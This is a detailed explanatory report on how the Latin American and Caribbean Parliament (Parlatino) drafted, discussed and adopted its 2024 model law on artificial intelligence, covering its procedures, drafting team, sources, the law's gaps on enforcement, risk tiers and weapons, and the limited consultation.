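# How the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament drafted and adopted its model law on artificial intelligence

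## What Parlatino is and what a model law does

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, usually called Parlatino, is a regional body made up of delegations of serving legislators from national parliaments. It cannot make law for any country, but its output includes model laws, which are non-binding texts that a national parliament may copy, adapt or ignore when it legislates. Its plenary, known as the Assembly, unanimously approved a model law on artificial intelligence (AI), the *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe*, on 5 December 2024.

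Latin American legislators founded Parlatino in Lima in 1964. Governments formalized it by treaty there in 1987, and it has been based in Panama City since 2008. Its president, the Cuban deputy Rolando González Patricio, told the December 2024 Assembly that Parlatino had more than 100 model laws, according to the minutes, Parlatino's *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024). He was still president when the next Assembly opened on 26 March 2026, according to its minutes, Parlatino's *XXXIX Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2026).

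Parlatino probably has 23 members. The preface to its *Model Law on Family Farming* (2017) refers to 23 countries of the region. In December 2024 the Secretary General, Juan Martín Rodríguez of Uruguay, reported 20 member parliaments present, but the attendance list in the same minutes names only 18 delegations. Argentina, Aruba, El Salvador and Venezuela are not on that list, but legislators from all four signed a 2015 Parlatino declaration reproduced by the Senado de México. Adding those four to the 18 gives 22, so 23 is a plausible current figure.

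### From proposal to approval

The Assembly is the highest organ. Below it are the permanent committees, the General Secretariat and the Board of Directors (Junta Directiva), which makes decisions between Assemblies. The Bureau (Mesa Directiva) is the smaller group of elected officers around the president. A delegation to the Assembly has at most twelve votes under both the Statute in force in 2015 and that year's reform proposal, which the Senado de México printed side by side. Under the existing Statute, each delegate could cast up to four votes, so a delegation of three could cast its country's full twelve.

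Parlatino's *Resolución Nº 1* (2008), which the Assembly adopted in December 2008, gives every organ the right to initiate a model law and also lets national legislators and ordinary citizens propose texts. Parlatino's general rulebook, the *Reglamento del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2016), called the Regulation below, sets most of the later steps. The Secretariat of Committees receives each proposal and passes it to the competent committee. Once an organ admits a draft, Parlatino counts as its sole author. Before the committee starts work, a legal advisory group of five legislators must give an opinion on whether the draft is lawful and relevant. The committee must consider that opinion but need not follow it.

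Parlatino has thirteen permanent committees. The Committee on Education, Culture, Science, Technology and Communication (the Education Committee) prepared the AI law. Each parliament that joins a committee has two votes there, and a delegate who attends alone casts both. A committee can deliberate without a quorum, but it can make decisions only if more than half of the parliaments accredited to it attend. When committees meet jointly, only a third of each committee's member parliaments need to attend. Decisions require a simple majority of those present. The members present must sign the minutes at the end of the meeting, and substantive changes made afterwards have no effect.

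The committee's officers and the Secretariat of Committees then decide whether to send the draft to the Board. If the committee did not reach consensus, they must attach a report of the vote, including dissents. The Board passes the draft to the Assembly "if it considers it pertinent" (*si lo considera pertinente*), so a draft can stop there without a plenary vote. The Bureau meets before the Board session that convenes the Assembly to check whether the projects comply with Article 16 of the Statute, and the Board may authorise only those that do.

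In the Assembly, members first debate whether the text is desirable and then go through it article by article, with five minutes per speaker on each. They can skip the debate and vote on the whole text if a simple majority agrees. Delegations vote publicly in alphabetical order, and someone must announce the numbers for, against and abstaining, along with the total present. Readers can check most of these steps in the minutes.

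The voting thresholds are less clear, because Parlatino has two sets of them.

| | 2008 resolution | 2016 Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quorum in the Board | Half of the members | Half of the members plus one |
| Majority in the Board | Two-thirds of members present | Simple majority of votes present; the president breaks ties |
| Quorum in the Assembly | None specified | Half plus one of accredited votes, and more than half of the member parliaments |
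| Majority in the Assembly | Simple majority of votes present | Half plus one of accredited votes |

The 2016 rule can require many more votes than the 2008 rule. If twenty delegations accredit twelve votes each, 240 in all, and delegates holding 150 of those votes are present, a model law needs 76 votes to pass under the 2008 rule and 121 under the 2016 rule.

It is debatable which set of rules governs. The Regulation is later, and the Board had the power to adopt it by majority vote under Article 23 of the Statute, quoted in Parlatino (2020). But the 2008 rules came from the Assembly and deal specifically with this kind of text. Article 53 of the Regulation also requires committees to follow the procedure for model laws in "the Regulation on the matter", which could mean a separate set of rules. Parlatino's *Ley Marco en Materia de Medicina Tradicional* (2009), on traditional medicine,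 invoked the two-thirds rule for the Board, but it predates the 2016 Regulation. The question hardly matters for the Assembly's vote on the AI law, since a unanimous vote with a valid quorum passes under either set of rules, but it could matter for the Board's vote.

None of these stages is a public consultation. Under Article 102 of the Regulation, Parlatino "will seek to" (*procurará*) involve citizens in its decisions and will create opportunities for hearings and consultations. The article sets no minimum period for a consultation and does not require one before approval.

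### What kind of instrument it is

Until 2016 Parlatino called its model laws framework laws. The 2008 resolution defined a framework law as a legislative act, approved by Parlatino's organs, that sets criteria for member countries to reach in order to bring their legislation closer together. These laws were less demanding than that definition suggests. The new name at least avoids confusion with national framework laws, which in many countries are ordinary binding statutes. In 2017 Parlatino explained that it had changed the name because the texts serve as guidance for member countries, and stated in the same publication that its resolutions do not bind member states. Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Minería Responsable y Trazabilidad de Minerales* (2026), on mining, contains similar wording, describing the model law as an instrument of reference to guide and strengthen national legal frameworks.

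A model law is a text, roughly in the form of a statute, that has passed through Parlatino's approval procedure. It has no legal force in any country, but national legislators can use it as drafting material. Under the 2008 procedure, it reaches the Assembly as a resolution. It is one tool of what Parlatino calls legislative harmonisation. In a methodological outline, Parlatino suggested starting with a comparative study of existing laws, then agreeing on principles, then proposing partial and full harmonisation, and finally writing framework codes.

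A model law has no signatories and no state becomes a party to it, whereas government representatives sign a treaty and states then approve it through their own constitutional procedures. Parlatino itself is based on a treaty, which plenipotentiaries signed in Lima on 16 November 1987. The Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 83 de 1988* (1988) approved that treaty and reproduces its text. Under the Regulation, a parliament that joins Parlatino has a year to ratify or approve the treaty. If it fails to, the Board either extends the deadline or suspends the parliament.

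The AI model law borrows from the European Union's AI regulation, which is binding and, like any EU regulation, applies directly in every member state without a national statute. Article 7.16 of the model law, on codes of conduct to prevent discrimination by AI systems, adapts material from the version of the EU regulation that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. In the model law, that material is advice to legislators about what a future national authority should do.

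Neither a declaration nor a model law is binding, but a declaration only records a position and gives a legislature nothing to enact. In the Havana declaration of June 2015, for example, legislators welcomed the United States' decision to remove Cuba from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Committees can issue declarations themselves, but they need the Board and the Assembly for a model law.

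After the Assembly approves a model law, Parlatino follows the 2008 procedure and sends the text to the member parliaments for consideration. The Regulation requires the vice-presidents, who head the national groups, to promote it in their congresses. The Uruguayan legislator Daisy Tourné told Portal Político, when discussing an earlier proposal on money laundering, that the laws are not binding but that members who approve them in committee should at least present them in their national parliaments. The Regulation sets no deadline for promoting a model law, and a national parliament is free to take no action on it.

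### What the AI law leaves to national parliaments

The AI model law has thirteen articles, preceded by a long Conceptual Note that Article 2 makes an inseparable part of it. Article 1 sets the modest aim of giving countries basic elements on which to form a judgment when they legislate on AI, whether they write a new law, update an old one or issue regulations. The model law is also offered to countries outside Parlatino. Under Article 3, if a country accepts the proposals, they should apply across its whole territory, in every productive sector, public or private, and in all activities of the state and of organised civil society.

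These provisions are addressed to legislators, and a parliament could not sensibly enact them as they stand. Other articles read like a finished statute. In Article 8, for example, "the national State" declares the rules on AI general and compulsory. But Article 9 gives people a fast legal action to defend their rights "under the protection of this model law" (*al amparo de la presente ley modelo*), a phrase that would make no sense in a national code. Anyone adopting the text would have to separate the drafting advice from the draft law and rewrite at least some of both.

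The larger gaps concern enforcement. Under Article 6, each country designates its own competent authority, in line with its constitution and institutions. Article 7 lists the authority's minimum functions, including judging infringements and imposing penalties "in accordance with the legal provisions". But the articles do not list infringements or set a scale of penalties, so those provisions do not exist until a national parliament writes them. Article 12 leaves the procedure for penalties to later regulation, but it requires the authority to summon the accused and allow them to present a defence and evidence. The accused must also be able to go to the administrative courts.

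Take a person whom a bank refuses a loan on the strength of an automated score. Article 5 includes a right to human review of any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms, which looks like an answer. A national parliament would still have to write down

- which systems count as AI, since the thirteen articles contain no definition and the discussion of the concept is in the Conceptual Note;
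- which office hears the complaint, with what budget and what power to demand records from the bank;
- how soon the bank must respond, and whether the refusal stands in the meantime;
- what the bank pays if it ignores the request, and whether the company that built the scoring system shares the liability.

The parliament would also have to fit all this to its existing banking, consumer and data protection laws. Article 11 covers that work in one sentence, under which each country "must" (*deberá*) make the administrative and legislative adjustments needed to meet the law's objectives, according to its own legal order and circumstances. The wording is mandatory, but it has no binding force until a country adopts the text.

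Under Article 13, which again applies only "in case of adoption", the law should take effect on the day it is published, and implementing regulations should follow as soon as possible, within whatever period the country finds convenient. A parliament that copied this literally could have a law in force before it had a procedure for applying penalties, and perhaps before it had a working authority. It would probably want to add a transition period, which the model law lacks.

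## Who decided on the law, who wrote it and what they drew on

The AI law grew out of an earlier Parlatino model law on neurorights, which are proposed rights to protect the brain and its data from technologies that can read or alter mental activity. On 10 December 2021 Parlatino held a seminar on regulating neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms. Guido Girardi, who chaired the Chilean Senate's committee on the challenges of the future, gave a definition of AI there that Parlatino later adopted in the AI law. Walter Muñoz, a Costa Rican deputy who chaired Parlatino's human rights committee, spoke about neurorights, and the drafters of both laws used his talk.

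The Technical Coordination, an office at Parlatino's headquarters, presented the *Guía para la Elaboración de la Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos* (2022), a guide for drafting the earlier model law on neurorights. That law, the *Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos para América Latina y el Caribe* (2023), drew heavily on studies by the Chilean Senate. While working on neurorights, the drafters concluded that brain-computer interfaces and AI were the two main threats to mental privacy and personal autonomy. The neurorights law has two paragraphs on AI, one on developing it along the humanist lines favoured by UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and one on its place in schools. Both reappear in the AI law with few changes.

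Four committees then discussed AI together in Panama City on 29 June 2023, according to the minutes (Parlatino, *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación*, 2023). Luis Del Vasto, director of information sciences at Panama's government innovation authority, told the legislators that AI has no single definition. He recommended the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as points of reference. When the Uruguayan senator Sebastián Sabini asked how urgent it was to legislate, Del Vasto answered that legislation was very important and should take an ethical approach and protect personal information. Eduard Braam, a senator from Curaçao, objected that many of the solutions on offer came from Europe and largely did not suit the Caribbean. The minutes record no decision to draft a law.

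At the same meeting, Ramiro Gutiérrez, the Argentine deputy who chaired the citizen security committee, presented an addendum to Parlatino's framework law on firearms. The addendum covered autonomous weapons, which select and hit targets with minimal human involvement. Rodrigo Bentaberry, an Argentine criminal lawyer and criminologist, spoke about organised crime and the weapons that the war in Ukraine would leave behind.

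The AI law later stated these warnings more strongly. In the minutes, Gutiérrez says that arsenals outlast conflicts and often reach criminals. In the AI law's account of the meeting, autonomous weapons end up with organised crime in most cases where they are used. The minutes are a summary, so Gutiérrez may have said more, but Parlatino gives no evidence for this stronger claim. Charbonet told legislators in March 2024 that the law covered military uses of AI, but none of its thirteen articles mentions weapons.

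### The decision in Montevideo

On 25 September 2023, Parlatino's Education Committee decided to write the law. It was meeting in Uruguay's Legislative Palace because of the Second World Summit of Committees of the Future, which ran until 27 September. Committees of the future are parliamentary committees that study long-term change. A Paraguayan deputy's mission report to the Cámara de Diputados (2023), Paraguay's lower house, confirms from outside Parlatino that the summit took place and dealt with AI. The account of the committee's decision rests on Parlatino's documents alone.

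The proposal for an AI law came up under the seventh and last item on the committee's agenda, a review of its activities, although the agenda did not list such a law. Alfredo Jiménez Barros, who was Parlatino's technical coordinator and the committee's adviser, not a legislator, presented the review. According to the minutes, Parlatino's *XXXIX Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2023), he said that he and the Cuban deputy Miguel Enrique Charbonet, who was chairing, saw a need for the committee to write a model law on AI with the support of its "strategic allies". Charbonet then asked the committee to reconfirm a different model law, on cultural feasibility in planning, and discussed the meetings planned for 2024. The committee unanimously approved everything under the item.

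That vote is weak evidence of considered support for an AI law. The minutes record no debate on the proposal, no outline of the law's possible contents and no vote count. At the end of the meeting, the committee put the draft's progress on the agenda for its next meeting, along with university degrees and emotional education.

It is also unclear whether the committee had a quorum. It had met jointly with the human rights committee for most of the day, but separate minutes, Parlatino's *Sesión Conjunta de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2023), show that the joint session ended before the seventh item. So the ordinary quorum of more than half of the accredited parliaments presumably applied again. The attendance list shows Education Committee members from eight parliaments, which is enough only if no more than fifteen were accredited. The minutes do not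 give that number or mention the legal advisory group's opinion, which is due before a committee starts work. Since the vote only started the drafting, these gaps probably matter less than they would at the approval stage.

Parlatino quotes the summit's final declaration at length as background to the law. The declaration calls for AI regulation that takes account of ethics, the technology's evolution and the need for innovation. It may well have influenced the drafting, but it came too late to explain the committee's decision. The committee voted on the first day of the summit, and Jiménez Barros spoke of the topics that the summit was going to discuss.

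### The drafting team

Parlatino credits an international team of nine people, who worked without pay or other reward if that is what "disinterestedly" (*desinteresada*) means here.

| Contributor | Affiliation in the credits |
| --- | --- |
| Guillermo Anlló | UNESCO's science office, Montevideo |
| Miguel Enrique Charbonet | Cuban parliament; Education Committee |
| Lydia Garrido | UNESCO Chair in Sociocultural Anticipation and Resilience, Uruguay |
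| María Fernanda González | Quantum physicist from Colombia; founder of Fregata Space, Spain |
| Rodrigo Goñi Reyes | Uruguayan parliament |
| Alfredo Jiménez Barros | Parlatino headquarters, Panama |
| Eleonora Lamm | UNESCO's science office, Montevideo |
| Víctor López Cabrera | Universidad Tecnológica de Panamá |
| Verónica Violant Holz | Universidad de Barcelona; International Observatory on Hospital Pedagogy |

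Of the nine, only Charbonet and Goñi were legislators. The credits also thank Parlatino staff, including the legal adviser Raquel Torrijos, and two interns from the Universidad de Panamá. UNESCO's science office had already supported Parlatino's model laws on science policy and on giving legislation a scientific basis. Five of the nine (Charbonet, Garrido, Goñi, Jiménez Barros and Violant) had attended the Montevideo meeting, so the "strategic allies" were largely people who already worked with the committee.

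The credits do not show who wrote which part. A few passages suggest Violant's influence. She specialises in the education of children in hospital, and under the law, countries should teach AI in hospitals and protect the schooling of sick children. The Conceptual Note also cites a 2001 article she co-wrote on creativity in university teaching. Most of the text has no similar clues to who wrote it.

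Charbonet was the law's political sponsor. He was the committee's first vice-president and had been chairing it since at least December 2022, when he led the meeting recorded in Parlatino's *XXXVII Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2022). Corina Cano, a Panamanian deputy, was the committee's president in March 2024. She opened the meeting that discussed the draft that month, then handed the chair to Charbonet, according to Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024). Cano is neither among the nine contributors nor on the attendance list for Montevideo. By 2 December 2024 the committee had a new president, Lilia Batista Rodríguez, who led the meeting recorded in Parlatino's *XLI (41ª) Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología* (2024).

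Jiménez Barros was the link to the permanent staff. He announced the proposal in Montevideo, took part in the drafting and ran the office that had presented the neurorights guide. That experience may have given him a lot of influence over the text, but the documents do not show how much.

Neither the credits nor the Montevideo minutes name a rapporteur, the member who in many parliaments is formally responsible for a draft and reports on it to colleagues. Charbonet came closest to that role by presenting the draft in March 2024, but the minutes list him only as first vice-president and acting president.

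### How the drafters assembled the text

The drafting took a little over five months. A footnote in the Conceptual Note gives the results of web searches made on 5 January 2024, and Charbonet had a full draft to present on 7 March.

The team started from the neurorights law. Both laws have thirteen articles under the same three headings, and most of the articles correspond. Article 2 is nearly identical in the two, with "AI" in place of "neurorights". Parlatino acknowledges in a footnote that parts of Article 7 come from the neurorights law and from its 2022 model law on science, technology and innovation. The AI law's theory comes first, as the Conceptual Note, rather than in an annex as in the neurorights law.

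The first half of the Note discusses what AI is. The drafters begin with "intelligence", quoting dictionaries, psychologists and biologists, and decide that it is everything these sources describe and probably much more. They concede that this does not clarify the matter. They then repeat Del Vasto's four approaches to AI (systems that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans or act rationally) and adopt Girardi's definition from the 2021 seminar as their basis.

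Girardi's definition of AI combines two definitions. The first is a machine's ability to show human capacities such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning. The second covers systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. A program that scores loan applications is not creative and does not plan, so it arguably fails the first definition, but it could meet the second. A parliament that wanted to regulate such programs would have to use the second definition instead of the first.

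The other half of the Note is about ethics. Its most useful passage comes from a 2019 article by the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina Orts about a robot that came third in a 2018 municipal election in a Tokyo district, with 4,013 votes. Cortina distinguishes a politician who uses an AI system to help make decisions from a system that makes them itself. That distinction gives some support to the right to human review in Article 5.

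The drafters took four values and ten principles from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The values include human rights and the health of the environment, and the principles include proportionality, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The Note lists them by title and refers readers to UNESCO for the explanations. It also adds several ideas from education theory, such as "transdisciplinarity" and *religar*, roughly the joining and separating of knowledge. It is unclear how an AI regulator would apply these ideas.

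The Note also reproduces the 23 Asilomar principles, which researchers drew up in January 2017 at a conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Some of them are about much larger dangers than anything in the articles:

- Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.
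- Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, in ways that could quickly increase their quality or number.
- Principle 18 says that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

The Asilomar principles have a formal place in Parlatino's model law, because Article 5 names them among the law's foundations and Article 2 makes the whole Note part of the law. But this does not make it a law on catastrophic risk, since no article requires developers to test a system for dangerous abilities or sets out what an authority should do if it finds one. The closest provision is Article 7.3(f), which gives the authority the task of keeping up with new developments, including reinforcement learning and generative AI.

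Article 5 lists fundamental rights, most of them from a declaration on human rights in digital environments that the Universidad de Deusto in Bilbao issued on 26 November 2018. The drafters reproduced sixteen rights from it. Most are about the internet, such as the right to disconnect, the right to decide what happens to one's accounts after death, and net neutrality. Only two deal mainly with automated decisions, namely the right to meaningful information about the logic behind them and the right to human review. The drafters added four rights, on compensation for harm, alternative ways to settle disputes, respect for a gender perspective, and protection against algorithmic bias. These fit a law on artificial intelligence better than most of the Deusto rights do. Article 5 ends by recommending neurorights.

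### The quality of the drafting

The drafters used some good sources, including UNESCO's recommendation, the European Commission's 2021 proposal and articles from Spanish academic journals. They also relied on commercial web pages for important passages. The Note's history of AI, which skips the 1970s, and its main list of ethical problems come from a 2023 post by Pablo Huet on OpenWebinars, an online training site. The definition of a chatbot comes from an IBM page, and the sources on neurorights include a page by the power company Iberdrola.

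These choices matter more than in an ordinary background paper because the drafters changed Article 2. The neurorights law requires people applying it to respect the philosophical and conceptual bases in its annex. The AI law requires them to respect those in the Conceptual Note, as well as "its sources and the references" in them (*sus fuentes y las referencias en ellas constantes*). Read literally, this would oblige a national regulator to respect everything the note cites, including a training company's blog post. Presumably nobody intended that, and a parliament using the text should delete the phrase.

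A footnote credits one passage in the Note to ChatGPT, without giving the version, date or prompt. The passage divides AI into "weak" systems, which do specific and limited tasks, and "strong" ones, which would have general intelligence equal to or greater than a human's. The drafters deserve credit for disclosing this, and the passage does little direct harm because the distinction is common. But it is a poor basis for legislation, since readers cannot trace it to a source and ChatGPT itself does not fit neatly into either category. López Cabrera, one of the nine contributors, told legislators in March 2024 that programs of this kind work by probability and that their results may or may not be reliable.

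Article 7 of the AI law also shows signs of hurried editing, as it skips from paragraph 7.5 to 7.7. In the neurorights law, 7.5 is about early childhood, 7.6 about informing the public of risks, and 7.7 about updating constitutional rights. The AI law has the public information paragraph as 7.5 and the constitutional one still as 7.7, so someone probably removed the childhood paragraph, moved the next one up and forgot to renumber the rest. In July 2024 a legislator referred to a paragraph 7.5 on children, according to Parlatino's *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024). An older version may still have been circulating, or the legislator may have meant 7.15, which covers children's rights.

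Other errors are easy to find in Parlatino's text:

- Article 4 still calls the law a draft (*Proyecto*), as the same article of the neurorights law does.
- Article 5 recommends that "the model law" consider neurorights, so the law is giving advice to itself.
- Article 5 also relies on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and says that the Note cites them, but they appear in neither the Note nor the endnotes.
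- A footnote divides the 23 Asilomar principles into three groups of five.

None of these would be hard to fix. They do suggest that nobody checked the whole text closely against its sources.

The neurorights law had already attracted criticism on similar grounds. Borbón (2025), in *What a NeuroRights legislation should not look like*, found that most of the more than 90 footnotes in the law's annex cited internet sources, including Wikipedia, blogs and YouTube videos. In August 2023, a month before the Montevideo decision, he ran the annex through Turnitin, a service that compares documents with existing text, and got a 69% match. He notes that a match is not in itself proof of plagiarism. His findings do not apply directly to the AI law, whose drafters put most of the borrowed passages in quotation marks or indented blocks and gave a source. But Article 5 of the AI law refers legislators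 to the neurorights law, so its weaknesses are still relevant.

Borbón also criticises the breadth of Article 2 of the neurorights law, arguing that a law in need of "permanent" reform is a problem. This seems to misread the article, which is broad so that the law won't need constant amendment. The drafters reasoned that everything to do with neurorights advances continuously and ever faster, so the law should leave the people applying it wide room to take in new developments. Article 2 of the AI law gives the same reason for AI. The preamble to the neurorights law adds that a broad text is easier for countries with different legal systems and economies to adapt. This second argument seems stronger, given that Parlatino was writing for more than twenty parliaments.

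Still, neither argument justifies the AI law's largest omission, which is that it has no risk tiers or list of prohibited uses. The EU's regulation bans certain uses of AI and sets strict duties for others that it classes as high-risk. The drafters knew about the European approach, and the definition they adopted from the 2021 seminar includes a warning against treating simple advisory systems like complex algorithms that automatically carry out decisions about individuals. Yet the articles apply the same general rights and functions to a shop's product recommendations and to a system that decides who receives a welfare payment.

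Fast technical change is a good reason to leave particular techniques out of a law, but a much weaker reason to leave out particular uses. A rule against denying someone a welfare payment without human review would still make sense if the software behind the decision changed completely. Article 5 comes close to such a rule, but it covers every automated decision that affects rights, with no indication of which ones a small regulator should look at first. The drafters could have offered risk tiers and prohibitions as clauses that any parliament could drop.

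## Who was consulted and what changed

Parlatino names nine experts who helped write the model law and documents two periods in which legislators could send comments. Its minutes do not mention any written comments arriving in either period. The only evidence that it heard outside organisations is a question from a civil-society guest in July 2024, after which the Education Committee agreed to accept comments from anyone.

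### The joint meeting of March 2024

Legislators first discussed the draft in Panama City on 7 March 2024, at a joint meeting of the education, citizen security and health committees. Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) and an article by the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina both covered the meeting and called the text a draft. They share enough phrases that both probably follow a Parlatino press release, so the details of the discussion depend on Parlatino's minutes.

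The agenda allotted two hours to the AI law and a proposal on emotional education together. Gutiérrez, the security committee's chair, spoke by video link about the ownership of personal data, brain-computer interfaces and the trade in human organs. Charbonet then described the structure of the law and the team behind it. Nine other legislators spoke, mostly to praise the initiative or to call for ethical rules. Three of them raised more specific problems:

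- Arthur Vallejo, a senator from Aruba, asked how the law dealt with AI in weapons.
- Mónica Palacios of Ecuador said that people in her country had used AI to attack politicians, and wanted the ethics of AI to extend to politics.
- Eduard Braam of Curaçao said that AI could help countries that lack basics such as water, but that it becomes a source of discrimination where people have no internet access.

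None of the nine proposed any wording. Charbonet agreed with Braam and referred members to another Parlatino model law, on internet access. Article 5 of the published AI law also includes a right to universal internet access. If the March draft already included it, Charbonet could have given a more direct answer by citing it.

Palacios's point came up again in the afternoon, during a discussion of parliamentary offices that study the future. Rodrigo Goñi, one of the nine contributors, said that AI now let any citizen produce forgeries that could wreck an election. He wanted criminal penalties for false messages and images that damage people, parties or institutions. Sebastián Sabini, from a rival Uruguayan party, agreed on the need to prevent and punish such acts. But the law's articles do not mention elections or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). The closest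 provision, in Article 5, gives people a right to have their privacy, image and honour protected against harmful content, but it sets no penalty.

Víctor López Cabrera, another contributor, warned the legislators that companies train large language models mostly on data from outside Latin America, and that the parameters for diagnosing an 80-year-old in rural Panama differ from those for an 80-year-old in Switzerland. Both points matter to anyone importing a medical system. He also told members that superintelligence was not expected until 2100 or 2150. Many researchers thought it could come much sooner, but the minutes do not record anyone telling the legislators so. His forecast is also in tension with one of the Asilomar principles in the law, which advises against assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

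### The deadline of 30 April

Parlatino had handed out the draft at the meeting, and the Secretary of Committees, Ricardo Velázquez Meza, promised to send it to all members of the three committees. Louisette Christiaans-Yarzagaray, a senator from Aruba, asked for enough time to read and analyse it. Charbonet proposed sending it by the following week and giving members until 30 April, and nobody objected.

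If the text went out on 15 March, members had 46 days to read about thirty pages, which seems reasonable for people who read Spanish easily. But 17 of the 38 legislators on the attendance list came from Aruba and Curaçao, where Dutch and Papiamento are official languages. The minutes contain no mention of a translation, though Parlatino may have provided one.

It is less clear what the comments could have affected, because the AI law was already due to go before the Bureau that afternoon and the Board the next day, according to the same minutes.

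Parlatino does not report how many people, if any, commented on the AI law by 30 April. The minutes of the committee's next meeting, in July, record that "no communication" had arrived by a deadline, but this refers to a different model law, on cultural feasibility, for which the Board had set a 60-day period.

### Whether the law covers weapons

In the March discussion, Vallejo noted that the European Parliament had taken a position on AI in weapons and asked how this applied in the model law. Charbonet answered that the law covered the military use of AI, and added that the region's heads of state had declared the region a zone of peace ten years earlier. Gutiérrez then pointed to the firearms law and the addendum he had presented in June 2023.

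In the published text, Parlatino deals with weapons only in the background section and in the Asilomar principle against an arms race. The background section comes before the Conceptual Note, so Article 2 does not make it part of the law. The principle is one sentence long and contains no provision that a legislature could enact.

Charbonet could have relied on Article 3, which applies the law to all state activities, presumably including those of the armed forces. But the law has no provision on whether a country should ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. The right to human review of automated decisions would be little use to someone hit by such a weapon, because the review would come after the strike.

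The drafters probably did not cut material on weapons from the March draft, since Charbonet described a draft with the same three parts as the published law. He probably overstated his answer, and Gutiérrez was right to send members to the firearms law instead. Leaving weapons out of the articles was defensible in itself. The EU's AI regulation also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

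### What the drafters revised

The drafters changed the text after the three committees met in March 2024. Article 7.16 is based on an EU text dated 13 March, six days after that meeting, so the published text cannot be identical to the one members received there.

To address the risk that AI systems will repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones, Article 7.16 directs national authorities to draw up codes of conduct and encourage others to do so. The codes should cover preventing harm to vulnerable people, accessibility for people with disabilities, and gender equality. In the EU regulation, codes of this kind are voluntary for companies. Article 7.16 does not specify whether they would be voluntary in Latin America, so a parliament using it would have to decide.

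The European Parliament's vote that day is enough to explain the change, so the date is not evidence that anyone's comments led to it. The drafters could even have added the paragraph before sending the text to members the following week. The update was also narrow, as the Conceptual Note still refers readers to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. From the much later version of the same regulation, the drafters took a paragraph on codes of conduct but not the list of prohibited uses.

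### The conference of July 2024

Parlatino held its interparliamentary conference on AI in Panama City on 4 July 2024. The conference lasted only one morning, and the accompanying committee meetings ran until 5 July. Five committees attended: education, human rights, agriculture, labour and political affairs.

The main outside partner was CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Parlatino, González Patricio told the December Assembly that the parliament had rearranged its committees' timetable to fit in forums planned with CAF and other institutions. At the July conference, Enrique Zapata of CAF's digital transformation team gave the keynote speech. Charbonet presented the model law in a 45-minute slot, followed by half an hour for questions, according to the programme in Parlatino's minutes.

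Zapata spoke about a CAF guide to designing national AI policies. A deputy who attended for the agriculture committee summarised it at length for the Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2024). Only six of the region's 33 countries had a national AI strategy in force. The guide recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and describes CAF's work on one with Brazil's data protection authority. No article of the model law provides for a sandbox.

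Another deputy, Liz Acosta Brítez, reported to the Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2024) that CAF also advised governments to involve interested groups from the earliest stages of a policy. It recommended identifying those groups, choosing channels for hearing them, preparing material for them to discuss and following up afterwards. CAF reasoned that participation makes a policy more legitimate and people more willing to comply voluntarily. The advice was for national strategies, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model law, which nobody has to follow. Parlatino had a complete draft by July, and the minutes mention no consultation plan of this kind.

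The subregional parliaments played a smaller part than Parlatino seems to have intended. Both Paraguayan reports reproduce a programme for a panel with the Central American, Amazonian, Andean and Mercosur parliaments. It lists two speakers each for the Central American and Amazonian parliaments and none for the others. The programme in the minutes lists only Charbonet and Karol Paredes, the Amazonian Parliament's vice-president for Peru. The Paraguayan deputies may have copied an earlier version of the programme.

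The participants' views on the model law are unknown. Medina Minaya (2024), a Peruvian congressman who attended, reported that legislators debated it widely, but the education minutes record only that the conference followed its programme. They do not summarise any speech, question or answer from the morning.

### The declaration

Parlatino's *Comisión de Derechos Humanos, Justicia y Políticas Carcelarias* (2024) confirms that the conference approved a declaration. The declaration does not mention the model law. In Parlatino's *Declaración*, the legislators say every country in the region should have its own AI policies and rules, and they call for an international convention on AI. They also want AI to improve working conditions, respect the region's cultural diversity and do little or no harm to the environment.

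The declaration goes further on dangerous systems than the articles of the law do. It calls for risk assessment during design, and for rules that allow authorities to prevent, detect or suspend systems whose dangers they consider unacceptable. It also describes autonomous weapons as a serious danger to peace and security. These would have been useful additions to the law, which has no procedure for suspending a system, but the legislators did not ask the drafters to make them.

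The declaration and the law share some text. Three of the declaration's recitals closely follow sentences from Pablo Huet's OpenWebinars post, which the Conceptual Note quotes and credits. The declaration gives no source for them. It probably draws on the Note, which makes it odder that the declaration doesn't mention the law.

### An amendment and a second deadline

The Education Committee returned to the law that afternoon, in a half-hour item listed on the agenda as a review of activities and "approval" of the AI law. The minutes record no vote on the law as a whole, but they do record one amendment. Sara Concha of Chile asked the committee to add the rights of children and adolescents to Article 5, and the committee agreed.

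That addition is the only specific amendment that the minutes attribute to a legislator, but it is missing from Article 5 of the published law, which national parliaments can download. Article 7.15 refers to treaties on child protection, but it is in a list of the national authority's duties, and Concha had asked for an entry among the fundamental rights. Parlatino may have posted a version from before July, or its staff may have forgotten the change.

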